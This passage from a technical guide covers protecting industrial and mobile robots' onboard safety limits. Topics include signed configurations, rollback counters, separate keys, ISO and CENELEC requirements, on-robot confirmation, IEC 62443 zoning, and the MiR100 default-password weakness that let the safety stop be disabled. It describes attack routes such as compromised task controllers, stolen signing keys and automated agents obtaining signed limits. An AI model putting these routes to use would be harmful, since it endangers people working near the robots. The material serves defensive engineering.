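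Rollback protection uses a counter that can only go up to prevent old signed settings from being reloaded. The safety controller stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower, so it won't load version 7 after version 8. If the firm rebuilds the fence and wants the old limit back, the integrator must sign the same values again as version 9, which requires somebody to approve them for the site as it is now.

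The version counter has to be in storage that a factory reset or a restored backup does not change. Otherwise, resetting the robot would make it accept older signed settings again. Replacing the safety controller causes a similar problem, because the new one starts counting from zero. A technician fitting a spare should first load the current configuration and check its version against the operator's records. Firmware needs its own counter, since an old signed firmware version may lack the rollback check.

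The term "rollback" causes some confusion because CENELEC's draft uses it for a response to a failed check. The draft's integrity and authenticity requirements do not mention refusing old signed settings. At its highest level, the draft does require communication protocols to reject replayed messages. Such a protocol would detect a recording of January's transmission, but would accept January's file sent over a new connection.

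### When the task controller does the checking

Some designs might leave signature checking to the task controller, which usually has more computing power and already handles downloads. The task controller checks the file and passes the values to the safety controller over an internal connection. The safety controller cannot verify that the values were checked, so anyone who takes over the task controller can set any limit the safety controller will accept.

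The task controller is also easier to take over than the safety controller, because it runs the network services, receives the AI model's instructions and is updated most often. Safety controllers exist largely to protect against a faulty or compromised task controller. In this design, the safety controller still protects the robot's motions from such a task controller, but not its safety settings.

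The solution is for the task controller to deliver the signed file unopened. The controller can still block or delay a file, which might keep an old limit in force longer than the integrator intended, but it can't create a new limit.

Displaying the result raises the same problem, because if the task controller runs the technician's screen, a compromised one can show the old checksum. A better method is for the technician's own device to send a random number to the safety controller, which signs that number and the hash of its current configuration with a private key that never leaves the safety controller. The signed reply may pass through the task controller, which cannot forge it or reuse an earlier reply, since an earlier reply would contain a different random number. Comparing these replies across a fleet is part of the operator's monitoring.

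On a robot with no separate safety controller, the task controller has to check the signatures itself, so an attacker who gains full control of it while it is running can bypass the check. Secure boot still makes it harder to replace the software permanently.

### Separate keys for models and safety settings

A fleet operator needs a release key to sign new AI models for its robots, and may want to use the same key for safety settings. If the operator releases a model every week and changes the safety settings twice a year, the key has to be available 52 times a year, probably to a build server that packages and signs software automatically. Anyone who can get a file signed by that server, including a software agent with permission to publish models, can then also get new speed limits signed.

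If safety settings have their own signing key, the operator or integrator can keep it offline, take it out twice a year and, if they wish, require several people to use it together. Someone who stole the key used to sign models could then send robots a bad model. That would be a serious problem, but the onboard limits are supposed to contain it.

Separate keys help only if the safety controller accepts each key solely for its intended purpose. If it accepts either key, an attacker needs to steal only one of them. The signed label on the file also matters, because a controller that checks only whether a signature is valid might accept data signed for a different purpose.

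The firmware key is more powerful than either, since new firmware can ignore the safety configuration. The maker normally holds this key, and the operator can do little beyond asking how well the maker protects it.

Integrators also go out of business, and a robot that accepts only a defunct firm's signature can never have its limits changed, even to make them stricter. Robots therefore need a way to replace the public key. Anyone who can replace the key can install their own and then sign any settings, so key replacement belongs in the inventory with the other routes for changing the limits.

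### What the ISO standards require

Clause 5.3.5 of ISO 10218-1:2025, "Parameterization of safety functions", is new in this edition. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it sets out principles for configuring safety parameters in software, including ways to verify them, such as generating checksums and identifiers. Clause 5.5.5 of Part 2, which requires parameters to be protected against unauthorised change, also sets requirements for integrators on checksums and verifying the configuration.

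Of the four tools, Hartmann and colleagues mention only checksums in their summary of the two clauses. Protecting parameters against unauthorised change could mean checking signatures or just putting a password on the settings menu. Because the summary doesn't reproduce the clauses in full, a buyer who wants signature checks should read the full text, and would be wise to put the requirement in the purchase contract anyway.

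Under the standard, a threat assessment can make encrypted protocols compulsory. These protect settings on their way to the robot, and a good protocol also detects tampering in transit. But it doesn't show that anyone approved the settings, so an impostor with an engineer's login can still send a 1.0 m/s limit over an encrypted connection.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Clause 5.3.6 of Part 1, on safety communications, sorts transmission networks into three categories taken from IEC 62280 and requires countermeasures against corruption, delay and masking (a message appearing to come from a source other than its real one). IEC 62280, a railway standard, calls for cryptographic techniques in its third category, which covers networks where unauthorised access cannot be ruled out. A robot that exchanges safety messages over such a network may therefore need cryptography. That cryptography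 would protect messages in transit but not a configuration stored on the robot.

Clause 6.3 of ISO 13849-1:2023, "Software based manual parameterization", sets the rules for setting safety parameters by software. The contents list from DIN, the German standards institute, shows subclauses on the requirements and on verifying the tool that sets the parameters. NewTec, a consultancy, says the edition's software chapter covers parameterization software and takes the protection of data into account.

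The previous edition, from 2015, gives an idea of what such rules contain. It required a dedicated tool from the supplier, with protection against unauthorised modification, for example a password. The tool had to limit entries to valid ranges and guard against corrupted or incomplete transfers. After transfer, the settings had to be confirmed, for example by sending them back to the tool for a person to check. These measures help protect against typing mistakes and faulty cables, but not against an attacker who has the tool and the password.

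On this evidence, neither standard requires a hash, an authentication code or a signature for stored safety settings, so a robot can meet both standards with a checksum and a password.

### What the draft European standard would add

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, wrote the draft standard prEN 50742 to support the EU's Machinery Regulation. CENELEC members could comment until 27 February 2026, and the text may still change. The draft goes further than the ISO standards by grading each safety function from level 0 to level 3 according to how easily someone could attack it and how bad the injury could be. Makers who already follow IEC 62443 can use requirements from that series instead.

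| Level | Typical situation | Check of stored settings | Check at installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Completely isolated safety system | None | None |
| 1 | An attack needs very specific circumstances | At startup; a checksum is enough | None |
| 2 | An attack has a reasonable likelihood | At startup and periodically; a checksum is enough | Authenticity, for example by signature |
| 3 | An attack is likely or almost certain, as on a connection to the internet | Cryptographic, at startup and periodically | Authenticity, by signature or equivalent |

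Robots that receive updates over the internet would normally belong at level 3, which also requires secure boot. But the draft allows a lower level when the possible harm is reversible, so a maker who judges that a robot could only bruise someone might choose level 2. That judgement depends on the limits being intact, because the same robot may break bones if its force limit is raised.

At Level 2, the robot verifies who approved the settings only when it installs them, and afterwards relies on a checksum. Someone who can write directly to the stored copy, bypassing installation, only has to get past the checksum.

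The draft lists cryptographic hashes, HMAC and CMAC among the acceptable checks at level 3. A robot that stores a hash beside its settings would arguably comply, but anyone able to change the settings could also replace the hash. The final text could fix this by requiring either a secret key or a reference value that the attacker can't reach.

The draft does not apply to machines installed before its publication, so it would not require changes to the logistics firm's existing robots. Their maker may be able to add signature checks for settings through a firmware update. Secure boot is harder to add because it depends on a starting program and a public key that nobody can rewrite, and an update cannot provide these if the robot's hardware has no place for them.

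## Deciding who may change a limit with passwords, keys and presence at the robot

Signatures protect settings that arrive as files, but engineers also type new limits on a teach pendant or send them from a laptop. The safety controller then has to decide whether to accept the change from whoever is making it. The usual methods, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. a password that everyone shares
2. a named account for each person, with a role
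3. an electronic key or card
4. a key switch on the machine
5. a confirmation that someone can give only at the robot
6. approval by two people

Most robots need more than one of these controls, because a key switch does not identify the person who turned it and a password does not show where the person entering it is.

### Passwords and named accounts

A shared password costs almost nothing to set up, and it stops a passer-by at the teach pendant or a technician who opens the wrong menu from changing a limit. It fails because many people have to know it. Technicians write it inside the cabinet door, and contractors remember it years after their last job. Firms put off changing it because they have to update every robot and tell everyone who needs it. If the logistics firm uses one password on all 2,000 robots, one leak exposes all of them to unauthorized changes, and the firm can't tell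 from its logs who used the password.

Named accounts give each person their own login, with a role that determines what they can do. An operator might start jobs, a technician might recalibrate joints, and only a safety engineer might change limits. When someone leaves, the firm closes one account. However, the firm has to keep the list of people and roles current on every robot, or run a central server that the robots consult. With a central server, the robots also need a way to let a technician log in when they cannot reach it. If that fallback is a shared password, the robots rely on this weaker method whenever the network is down.

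Accounts also tend to gain permissions over time. When a maintenance script fails because its account lacks a permission, the quickest fix is to give the account the safety engineer's role. After that, anyone who takes over the computer running the script can change limits. An account for a program or an AI agent should not have the right to change safety parameters, even if the person who set it up does.

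Both methods accept a correct password from anywhere the network reaches, so a thief in another country can use it as easily as the engineer standing at the robot.

### The default password on MiR's mobile robots

Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) makes wheeled robots that carry goods around factories and warehouses. Its MiR100 has safety-rated laser scanners connected to a safety controller, which cuts power to the motors when an object comes too close. According to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), an entry in the public catalogue of security weaknesses, the safety controller still had its default password. Someone who knew the password could disable the stop by replacing the controller's program, and could also change the scanner's configuration.

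The robot would have kept navigating, because its navigation did not depend on the safety controller. Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* that it would still have detected obstacles but not stopped for them, and that the change could also have disabled the emergency stop. They add that robots of this kind can carry up to 250 kg. An operator watching the robot deliver boxes would probably have seen nothing wrong, because a robot that plans its route well rarely needs the protective stop.

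Alias Robotics, the security firm that registered the weakness, and the US National Vulnerability Database both rated it 9.8 out of 10, or "critical". The score is high because an attacker could easily reach the controller over a network, without an account or any action by someone at the robot. The scale measures harm to data and to the working of the system, not injuries, so a weakness in an office server could get the same score.

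The entry names the MiR100 with software version 2.8.1.1 and earlier. The US database also lists these products, without version numbers:

- MiR's MiR200, MiR250, MiR500 and MiR1000
- Easy Robotics' ER200, ER-Lite, ER-Flex and ER-One
- UVD Robots' UVD

Zhu and colleagues, writing in September 2021, report that MiR had acknowledged and fixed the weakness. Neither their book nor GCVE gives the version that contains the fix. Bernhard Dieber, who co-wrote the book, is credited with finding the weakness, so the account is well informed, but it does not come from MiR.

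An operator with one of these robots should therefore ask the maker which version fixes the weakness, and whether installing it also replaces the password on robots already in service. A new password does not undo an earlier change to the program, so the operator should also compare the program on each safety controller with the maker's original. The operator can test the protective field by pushing a large box into it from the side, too late for the robot to steer around the box, and seeing whether the robot stops. The operator should never use a person for this test.

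### Electronic keys, cards and key switches

An electronic key or card stores a secret, and the safety controller requires proof that the key or card has it before accepting a change. This stops someone who has only learned a password. The firm has to buy readers, issue the cards and cancel lost ones, and a robot that is offline will accept a cancelled card until it receives the updated cancellation list. Some cheap cards only transmit a fixed number, which anyone with a suitable reader can copy.

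People also lend cards to colleagues and leave them in the reader. If the reader is connected to the task controller, an attacker who has taken over that computer may be able to reuse what the card sent. A card or key also doesn't always show that its holder is at the robot, because an engineer can plug a USB key into a laptop at home if the robot accepts it over the network.

A key switch is a lock on the machine with at least two positions, one for running and one for changing settings. If the switch is wired directly to the safety controller, and the controller rejects every change while the switch is in the running position, even somebody with all the passwords cannot widen a limit remotely. The switch is cheap, but the firm must look after the keys. With a different key for each robot, the logistics firm would need 2,000 keys, so it would probably choose one key that fits every robot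 and make a few dozen copies.

The most common failure with a key switch is leaving it in the position for changing settings, as happened at the plant where the TRITON malware reached the safety controllers in 2017. Technicians do this because it saves them a walk the next time they change a setting. A good switch releases its key only in the running position, so a technician has to lock the settings before taking the key away.

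The selector for a robot's operating mode works differently from a key switch that protects safety settings. According to ANSI, ISO 10218-1:2025 describes a selector that the user can lock in each position, for example with a key that can be removed in any position, and allows access codes instead. This suits an operating mode, because a technician may want to lock the robot in manual mode and keep the key. On a safety settings switch, such a key would let the technician leave with the settings unlocked. Replacing that switch with an access code would mean relying on a password again. A buyer who sees "key switch" in a brochure should ask which kind it is and what it locks.

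### Confirming a change at the robot

While a key switch is open, the robot may accept any change, including one that arrives over the network while a technician is working on something else. A confirmation at the robot applies to one particular change. It could work like this:

1. An engineer enters or sends the proposed safety configuration, and the safety controller stores it without using it.
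2. The robot stops and leaves automatic operation.
3. The safety controller shows the old and new values on a display that it controls itself.
4. A person at the robot compares them with the approved change.
5. The person logs in and holds down a button wired to the safety controller.
6. The controller applies the new values and keeps the robot out of automatic operation until someone has validated them.

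The controller should discard a proposed change if nobody presses the button within a few minutes. Otherwise an attacker could submit a change and wait for a technician to press the button for another reason.

The button has to be a physical part of the robot. A button on a screen offers less protection, because remote-support software may be able to press it. A wireless teach pendant isn't ideal either, since its radio may work from the next room. Hartmann and colleagues summarise the ISO 10218-2:2025 requirements for wireless pendants as pairing, detecting a lost signal and uniquely identifying the robot under control. These requirements help prevent a technician from commanding the wrong robot, but they don't establish that the technician is standing next to the robot.

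Anyone can walk up to a delivery robot on a pavement, so being at the robot does not show that someone has permission to change it. Step 5 therefore includes a login. Zhu and colleagues warn that robots often have exposed network or USB ports, and that this is especially a problem for mobile robots in places with little control over who enters.

Confirmation at the robot fails mostly through habit. A technician who has to confirm changes on 40 robots in a morning will stop reading the values after the first few. This is less likely if the display shows only the values that have changed, with any wider limit in a different colour. An impostor could also telephone the site, claim to be from the manufacturer and ask whoever answers to press the button. To guard against this, the person at the robot needs a written change request that they can check without relying on the caller.

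### Two people

Two-person approval means the controller accepts a change only after two people have approved it from separate accounts. It stops a single dishonest employee or a thief with one stolen login from changing a limit, and gives a second person the chance to notice a typing mistake. IEC 62443-3-3, which sets security requirements for whole industrial control systems, includes dual approval as an enhancement to its basic authorisation requirement.

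The standard requires dual approval only at Security Level 4, the highest of its four levels. Robot makers are likely to aim lower. In *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011*, a presentation on the draft robot standard, Universal Robots' compliance officer Nelson Shea (2022) offered Level 2 as a "reasonable guess" for the parts of a robot system that can affect safety, including changes to safety settings. *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an article from KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, also describes Level 2 as generally assumed to be adequate for those parts. Level 2 is meant to withstand deliberate attackers with simple means and general skills. It includes permissions tied to roles but not dual approval, so a buyer who wants dual approval should ask for it explicitly.

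The two people can do different jobs. A safety engineer in an office can approve the values once for all the robots at a site, and a technician can then confirm them at each robot. This costs much less than sending two people to every robot, and the engineer can check the values without rushing.

Requiring two approvals fails when the approvals aren't independent. On a night shift with one technician, the second person's password may be on a note beside the first. A manager may approve requests from a phone without opening them. Two software agents on the same computer count as one approver at most, because whoever controls the computer controls both. Nobody should need a second approval to stop a robot.

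### What it costs to visit 2,000 robots

If walking to a robot, confirming a new limit and testing it takes 20 minutes, doing so for the logistics firm's 2,000 robots would take about 667 hours, or more than eight working days for ten technicians. Changing the safety settings twice a year would take about 1,333 hours, which is less than one full-time job. Sending two people to every robot would double these hours.

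The time needed to visit each robot also slows down anyone trying to change the whole fleet without permission. An intruder would skip the tests and so need less than 20 minutes per robot. Even at two minutes each, changing all 2,000 would take about 67 hours, or eight shifts, in front of the people who work with the robots. If a colleague became suspicious after 40 minutes, the intruder would have reached 20 robots. A remote script that takes five seconds per robot could change the whole fleet in under three hours, and much faster if it contacted many robots at once.

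Requiring a person to be at the robot to change a limit prevents the same change from reaching every robot at once. It does little to protect one robot from an insider. A technician with a login and two minutes alone with a robot can raise its speed limit, and that robot could then injure someone.

The firm loses that benefit if it asks the maker for one button that confirms a change on all the robots at a site. It is likely to ask, because it can see the expense of 83 shifts in its accounts but not an attack that never happened. A button for each group of ten robots in a room might be a reasonable compromise. Staff would walk less, and an intruder would still have to visit 200 rooms.

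Requiring someone to confirm settings at the robot need not delay urgent repairs. When a laser scanner breaks, a technician has to come to replace it anyway and can confirm the settings during the same visit. The harder case is a mistake that leaves robots too restricted to work, such as a new limit of 0.05 m/s across the fleet. Every hour of waiting then costs money, and managers will press for a remote way to raise the limit. If the firm builds one during such an emergency, it will probably remain afterwards.

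Long drives can add more work than a large number of robots. If a firm has one robot at each of 100 remote sites, each a three-hour drive from the nearest technician, a single round of changes takes about 633 hours, almost as long as for the 2,000 warehouse robots. The firm could instead ask someone already at the site, such as a shop manager, to confirm the change while an engineer watches by video. Each robot would still need a person present, so a script couldn't change all 100 on its own. But the manager can't validate the new limits and will probably press the button whenever the caller says to. Until a qualified person can visit, it is safer to keep the old limits, even if the robot runs slower.

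### Tightening remotely, widening only at the robot

Much of the burden comes from treating all changes alike. An operator that learns a speed limit is too high should not have to wait 83 shifts to lower it. An asymmetric rule lets people with the right role tighten limits remotely but widen them only at the robot.

To apply this rule, the safety controller must determine whether a change tightens or widens the limits. A new configuration is tighter only if it allows nothing that the old one forbade. If someone lowers the speed limit from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s and raises the force limit from 100 to 120 N in the same file, the robot could push harder, so the controller must treat the whole file as widening. The controller can compare maximum speeds and forces one by one, but for a permitted area it must check that the new area lies entirely inside the old one.

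Changes to some settings, such as the tool length or the choice of input signal for a gate, can't be classed as tightening or loosening a limit. The controller should require someone to be present at the robot for any change to these settings except payload, which changes with every box and needs separate checks.

The controller also needs a reference to compare new values with, and using the current values causes trouble. If an engineer lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s for a day of stocktaking, going back to 0.5 counts as widening, so the firm must visit all 2,000 robots to restore it. After doing this once, the engineers would stop lowering limits.

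It is better to compare new values with the last configuration that someone confirmed and validated at the robot. If the confirmed limit is 0.5 m/s, the engineer can remotely lower the active limit to 0.3 m/s and raise it back to 0.5 m/s, but the robot rejects 0.6 m/s. This also mostly solves the problem of the mistaken 0.05 m/s limit, because the firm can restore 0.5 m/s from the office.

But if the firm lowered the limit because the site had changed, as when it removed the fence, nobody should be able to raise it again remotely. The engineer therefore needs a second option that also lowers the confirmed limit, so that any later increase requires a visit. An intruder could misuse this option to slow every robot until someone visits it, leaving the firm with 667 hours of work. Requiring approval from a second person, who could be in another office, makes this harder without delaying ordinary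 temporary reductions.

### When a tighter limit causes harm

Tightening a robot's limits is not always safe, even though it only takes permissions away. Suppose a mobile robot is waiting in a corridor that leads to a fire exit when an engineer in another city removes that corridor from its permitted area. Because the robot is now in a forbidden area, the safety controller cuts power to the motors and the brakes hold the 200 kg robot in place. If the robot is 0.8 m wide and the corridor is 1.2 m wide, people have 0.4 m to get past, which could be fatal in a fire.

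Changing other limits can cause similar harm. If the speed limit drops from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s while a robot is moving at 0.9 m/s, the robot stops abruptly and a tall load may fall off. If an arm is pressing on someone's hand and stops when its force limit drops, it would hold the hand in place.

The rule therefore needs conditions on when a tighter limit takes effect and on who may send it. The task controller should first drive the robot slowly to a parking place under the old limits, and the safety controller should apply the new ones there. The safety controller should reject a permitted area that excludes the robot's current position or its route to the parking place. People nearby also need a way to release the brakes by hand and push the robot aside, which they would need anyway because a flat battery could leave a robot in the same corridor.

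Waiting for the robot to park can delay an urgent change, and a faulty task controller might never park it. A time limit, perhaps five minutes, would deal with both problems. When it expires, the new limits apply wherever the robot is, and the system alerts someone at the site. Some robots will then stop in bad places. The operator can reduce this risk by planning routes so that robots never wait in front of exits, and by making sure staff can move a stopped robot within a minute or two.

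With these conditions, the asymmetric rule still seems better than either alternative. Allowing all changes remotely exposes the whole fleet to one stolen login, and allowing none leaves robots running for weeks under limits that the operator knows are too high. A buyer who wants the rule should write it and the conditions for parking into the purchase contract.

### Remote control under ISO 10218-2

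Someone confirming a limit at a robot is close enough for it to hit them, so no one should be able to start the robot from elsewhere in the meantime. Hartmann and colleagues report that clause 5.7.6.3 of ISO 10218-2:2025 covers remote access and control, for example over a network, and defines the conditions for activating remote control and the priority of local control. Under local priority, commands from an AI model in a data centre should not interfere with a technician who has taken control at the robot.

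Earlier accounts of the draft give more detail, though the published wording may differ. Nelson Shea explained that a robot under local control must accept control from only one source at a time. According to KAN, only one control station may be active at a time, including stations for remote access. Both also report that any portable station that can start motion, including a phone or tablet, needs an emergency stop and a three-position enabling device. This device is a button that permits motion only while someone holds it halfway, and stops the robot if they let go or squeeze harder. A phone that only displays the robot's status needs neither, but an ordinary phone app that moves the robot would not comply.

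The single point of control may not be very reliable. Nelson Shea expected the standard to require performance level a, the lowest grade, which allows up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous operation. A technician working within reach of the arm should therefore not rely on local priority alone, but also hold an enabling device or lock off the power.

Clause 5.7.6.3 covers who may control the robot but not who may change its safety parameters. A robot could therefore ignore remote motion commands while a technician has local control and still accept a new safety configuration over the network. Somebody could then raise a limit from 0.5 m/s to 1.0 m/s while the technician is testing it. The operator can check for this by putting an out-of-service robot under local control and trying to load a configuration from the office. If the robot accepts it, the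 operator should disconnect each robot from the network before anyone validates its limits, and compare the configuration with the approved one again after reconnecting the robot.

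## Separating safety settings from the network with IEC 62443 zones

Disconnecting a robot from the network protects its settings while someone validates them, but a robot that takes instructions from a remote AI model cannot work while disconnected. The operator can instead restrict which computers can reach the safety controller and which messages they can send it. To do this under IEC 62443, a series of industrial security standards, the operator groups equipment with shared security needs into zones and allows communication between zones only through controlled connections, called conduits. Someone who takes over an office computer should then be unable to reach the robot's speed limits from it.

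### The procedure in IEC 62443-3-2

Part 3-2 of the series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), covers how to divide a system into zones and how much protection each one needs. A firm applying it would:

1. Define the system by listing its equipment, drawing a boundary around it and marking every point of access. The inventory of ways to change a safety setting supplies many of these points.
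2. Assess the worst that could happen if an attacker took over the system, without counting any protections.
3. Divide the system into zones and conduits.
4. Compare the worst case with the risk the firm is willing to tolerate. If it is higher, assess the threats, weaknesses, consequences and likelihood for each zone and conduit.
5. Set a target security level for each zone and conduit.
6. Count the protections already in place, and add more if the remaining risk is still too high.
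7. Write down the requirements, with a drawing of the zones, and have the managers responsible for the process approve them.

A firm that draws the zone boundary around the robot's casing leaves out the wireless network, the maintenance laptop and the cloud service, which are the most likely routes for an attack. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners abroad, points out that an unsecured radio link may be part of the network's edge even if it is missing from the network diagrams. Some robots contain a mobile modem for the maker's support staff, so the firm should ask about every radio in the robot.

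Many firms score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its consequence, each rated from 1 to 5. Suppose the logistics firm tolerates scores up to 5. It rates the consequence of a raised speed limit as 5 because someone could die. If the safety controller accepts changes from anywhere on the network, the firm rates the likelihood as 4, which gives a score of 20. A key switch that blocks all remote changes might lower the likelihood to 1 and the score to 5. These likelihoods are guesses, since nobody can measure a failure rate for attackers, but they help the firm compare protections.

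### Security levels and safety integrity levels

A security level (SL) describes the kind of attacker that a zone or conduit should withstand:

- SL 1: people who break a rule by accident or carelessness
- SL 2: deliberate attackers with simple means, general skills and few resources
- SL 3: attackers with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial control systems
- SL 4: attackers who also have extensive resources and strong motivation

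A safety integrity level (SIL) covers only faults, so a safety controller can meet SIL 3 and still accept new limits from anyone on the network. A firewall has no SIL because it performs no safety function, but it can meet security level (SL) 3 under IEC 62443. Neither grade can be converted into the other because attacks, unlike component faults, have no predictable average rate.

A firm can set one security level (SL) for a whole zone or a separate one for each of seven groups of requirements, such as system integrity and data confidentiality. Separate levels suit a safety controller, because its speed limit needs strong protection against changes but does not need to be kept secret. The firm might choose SL 3 for integrity and SL 1 for confidentiality. Makers also quote a capability level, which is the SL a product can reach if the user sets it up properly, so a controller capable of SL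 3 gives little protection while it still has its default password.

Security measures can also weaken a safety function, for example if a firewall delays a stop signal. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) gives guidance on using IEC 62443 with IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, including trade-offs between the two. It also notes that industry documents use the words "safety" and "security" in different senses, so a buyer should ask for both grades by their full names.

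### Which equipment needs its own zone

Part 3-2 numbers its rules as zone and conduit requirements (ZCR). Five of them determine what to separate:

- **ZCR 3.2:** Keep business systems, such as email and order processing, apart from control systems.
- **ZCR 3.3:** Keep safety-related equipment apart from other control equipment. If that is impossible, treat everything in the shared zone as safety-related.
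- **ZCR 3.4:** Put equipment that connects only temporarily, such as maintenance laptops and USB sticks, in its own zone. A handheld device that never connects to anything outside one zone can be an exception.
- **ZCR 3.5:** Keep wireless devices apart from wired ones.
- **ZCR 3.6:** Put devices that connect through an external network, such as a supplier's support computers, in their own zone.

ZCR 3.3 matters most for onboard limits. An attacker who controls the safety equipment can do the most harm, so that equipment usually needs a higher security level than the rest. Safety equipment can be separated physically, with separate devices and cables, or logically, with rules that keep two groups apart on shared equipment. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other US departments, also recommends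 separating control systems from safety systems.

An operator can arrange the zones on its own site but not those inside a robot. If the maker has put the safety controller and the task controller on one unprotected internal network, no firewall in the warehouse can separate them. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues warned in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017) that a device plugged into a robot controller's network port might be able to exchange messages with several of the controller's internal parts through an unfiltered connection. The operator should therefore ask the maker for a drawing of the internal network that shows what filters the messages to the safety controller.

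### Zones and conduits for one robot

For example, a robot at the logistics firm receives the AI model's proposals from a cloud service over the site's wireless network, and a technician occasionally connects a laptop to it. The target levels in the table are examples, and the firm would need to derive its own.

| Zone | Equipment | Reason for a separate zone | Example target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety controller, safety laser scanners, emergency stop, key switch | A change here can injure people (ZCR 3.3) | SL 3 |
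| Task | Task controller, cameras, motor drives | Runs the most software and gets the most updates | SL 2 |
| Wireless | The robot's radio | Its signal reaches beyond the building (ZCR 3.5) | SL 2 |
| Site gateway | A server and firewall that relay messages | Keeps outside computers from contacting robots directly | SL 3 |
| Temporary | Maintenance laptop, USB sticks | They also connect to other networks (ZCR 3.4) | SL 3 |
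| Cloud | AI model, maker's support service | External network (ZCR 3.6) | SL 2, by contract |
| Business | Order system, email | Different purpose and different owners (ZCR 3.2) | Set by the office IT department |

SL 3 seems a better target for this fleet's safety zone than the usual SL 2, because an attacker who spends months learning how one robot works can use that knowledge on all 2,000.

Under NCSC's "browse down" principle, a device used to administer a system should be at least as trusted as that system, so the laptop has the same security level target as the safety controller. A technician who reads email on the laptop and then connects it to the safety controller breaks this rule.

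The next table lists the messages each conduit may carry. "Inward" means towards the safety controller.

| Conduit | Inward | Outward |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and site gateway | Proposed motions, new AI models, signed files | Camera images, position, status |
| Business network and site gateway | Orders | Completed jobs |
| Site gateway and robot's radio | The same messages, after the gateway has checked sender and format | Camera images, position, status |
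| Robot's radio and task controller | Messages from the site gateway only | Camera images, position, status |
| Task controller and safety controller | Stop requests, stricter limits, payload, signed safety configurations that wait for confirmation at the robot | Status, reason for a stop, limits in force |
| Laptop and safety controller | New settings, by cable and only with the key switch turned | Current settings, fault records |

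Anything not in the table should be blocked by default, as NCSC also advises for traffic between zones. Besides checking addresses, some firewalls can distinguish commands that read a setting from commands that write it, so the gateway could let the maker's support staff read a speed limit but not change it. It could also reject values outside an expected range, such as a payload of 40 kg for an arm that can lift only 10 kg. But the gateway has to decrypt encrypted messages to inspect them, so anyone who takes it over can read and alter them. This is why the table gives the gateway a target of SL 3.

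Payload messages are the hardest to restrict. A value of 8 kg can be correct for one box and wrong for the next, so a range check catches only large errors. The safety controller could compare the value with the joint torques while the arm holds the box still.

A stricter design would let no messages into the safety controller. A data diode, whose hardware passes data in only one direction, could let the controller's status out and block all incoming data. This design would suit an arm bolted to a bench with one tool and one kind of workpiece. On the mobile robots, it would block payload updates and prevent engineers from tightening a limit remotely.

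The table has no conduit between robots. If all 2,000 robots can exchange messages over the wireless network, an intruder on one can try to get into the others. NCSC recommends restricting traffic down to individual devices where possible, so each robot should accept messages only from the gateway.

### When safety and task software share one computer

Suppose the firm also buys a robot on which the limit checks and the task software are two programs on one computer. Unless something reliably separates them, ZCR 3.3 makes the whole computer a safety-related zone. The camera drivers, the program that communicates with the AI service and the program that installs new models all come under the SL 3 target. The wireless link leads straight into the safety zone instead of reaching it through a narrow conduit between two controllers.

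Maintenance also takes more work, because every new AI model now changes software in the safety zone. CISA advises a formal review of every change to an industrial system, including whether it might affect safety systems. If each review took one working day, weekly releases would require 52 days of review a year for this type of robot alone. A firm under pressure to release models would probably skip some reviews.

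The maker can solve the problem by moving the limit checks to a small separate controller, but this requires new hardware. The maker can also divide the computer with a hypervisor, a program that gives each group of software its own memory and share of processing time. The hypervisor then becomes safety-related, and the maker has to show that a crash or overload in the task software cannot delay a stop. An operator who already owns the robot can do neither, but can keep it off the network and install updates by hand, or put a fence around it.

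### What a safety-rated protocol protects against

When a switch on a gate has to stop a robot across the room, the signal often travels over an ordinary network. Safety-rated communication protocols such as PROFIsafe make this acceptable by assuming that the network is unreliable and checking each message on arrival. In outline:

1. The sender adds a counter, an identifier for the connection and a checksum to each message.
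2. The receiver recalculates the checksum to find corrupted messages.
3. It checks the counter to find lost, repeated or out-of-order messages, and the identifier to find messages from the wrong device.
4. If no valid message arrives within a set time, it stops the robot.

Suppose an engineer's laptop sends the safety controller a speed limit of 1.0 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. The message passes every protocol check because it arrives intact, on time and in order from a device that is allowed to send it. None of these checks tests whether the value is safe for that aisle. The protocol would also accept a false report that the gate is closed if an intruder controlled the PLC that sends it.

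The checksum in such a protocol normally uses no secret key, so another device on the same network might also forge a valid message. Cryptography would stop that device but not the engineer's laptop, which is authorised to send changes. NCSC recommends secure versions of industrial protocols but accepts that encryption may not be feasible in time-critical safety applications. Where it isn't, the firm should document its other protections, such as a separate wired network for the safety zone. To catch a bad value from an authorised sender, the firm needs a check on the value itself, such as a ceiling in the firmware, a comparison at the robot or approval by a second person.

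### How often outsiders could reach robots

Quarta and colleagues looked for robots that anyone on the internet could contact. For about two weeks they searched Shodan and ZoomEye, which index internet-connected devices, for the greetings that robot controllers send when a computer contacts their file-transfer service. They counted 28 entries: nine each for FANUC and Yaskawa, five for ABB, four for Kawasaki and one for Mitsubishi. They describe the ABB results as three distinct controllers, so the number of robots may be slightly below 28. One of the three allowed access without a password. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to connect to any of them.

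They found many more industrial routers, which makers and service firms often use to reach a robot. A search for one brand, eWON, returned 1,044, though many of these probably had no robot behind them, since other industries use the same routers. Some makers used a private mobile network instead, and the researchers warned that if it was badly configured, any factory with that maker's robots could connect to the others.

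The same researchers sent a survey to 50 specialists in industry and universities, and 20 replied. About 30% of the 20 had robots accessible from the internet, and 76% had never had a professional security assessment. With so few replies, these percentages show only that the problem existed outside the search results.

These figures are from 2017 and are a poor guide to how many robots are exposed today. The searches covered one service from a handful of makers, so they probably missed many exposed robots even then. They would also miss a modern robot that connects out to a cloud service, because it need not accept incoming connections. For a fleet of such robots, the security of the cloud service matters more than the number of robots a search can find. An operator can get a current figure for its own site by searching for its public internet addresses, including unused ones, as the NCSC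 advises.

### Official guidance on connecting AI to industrial systems

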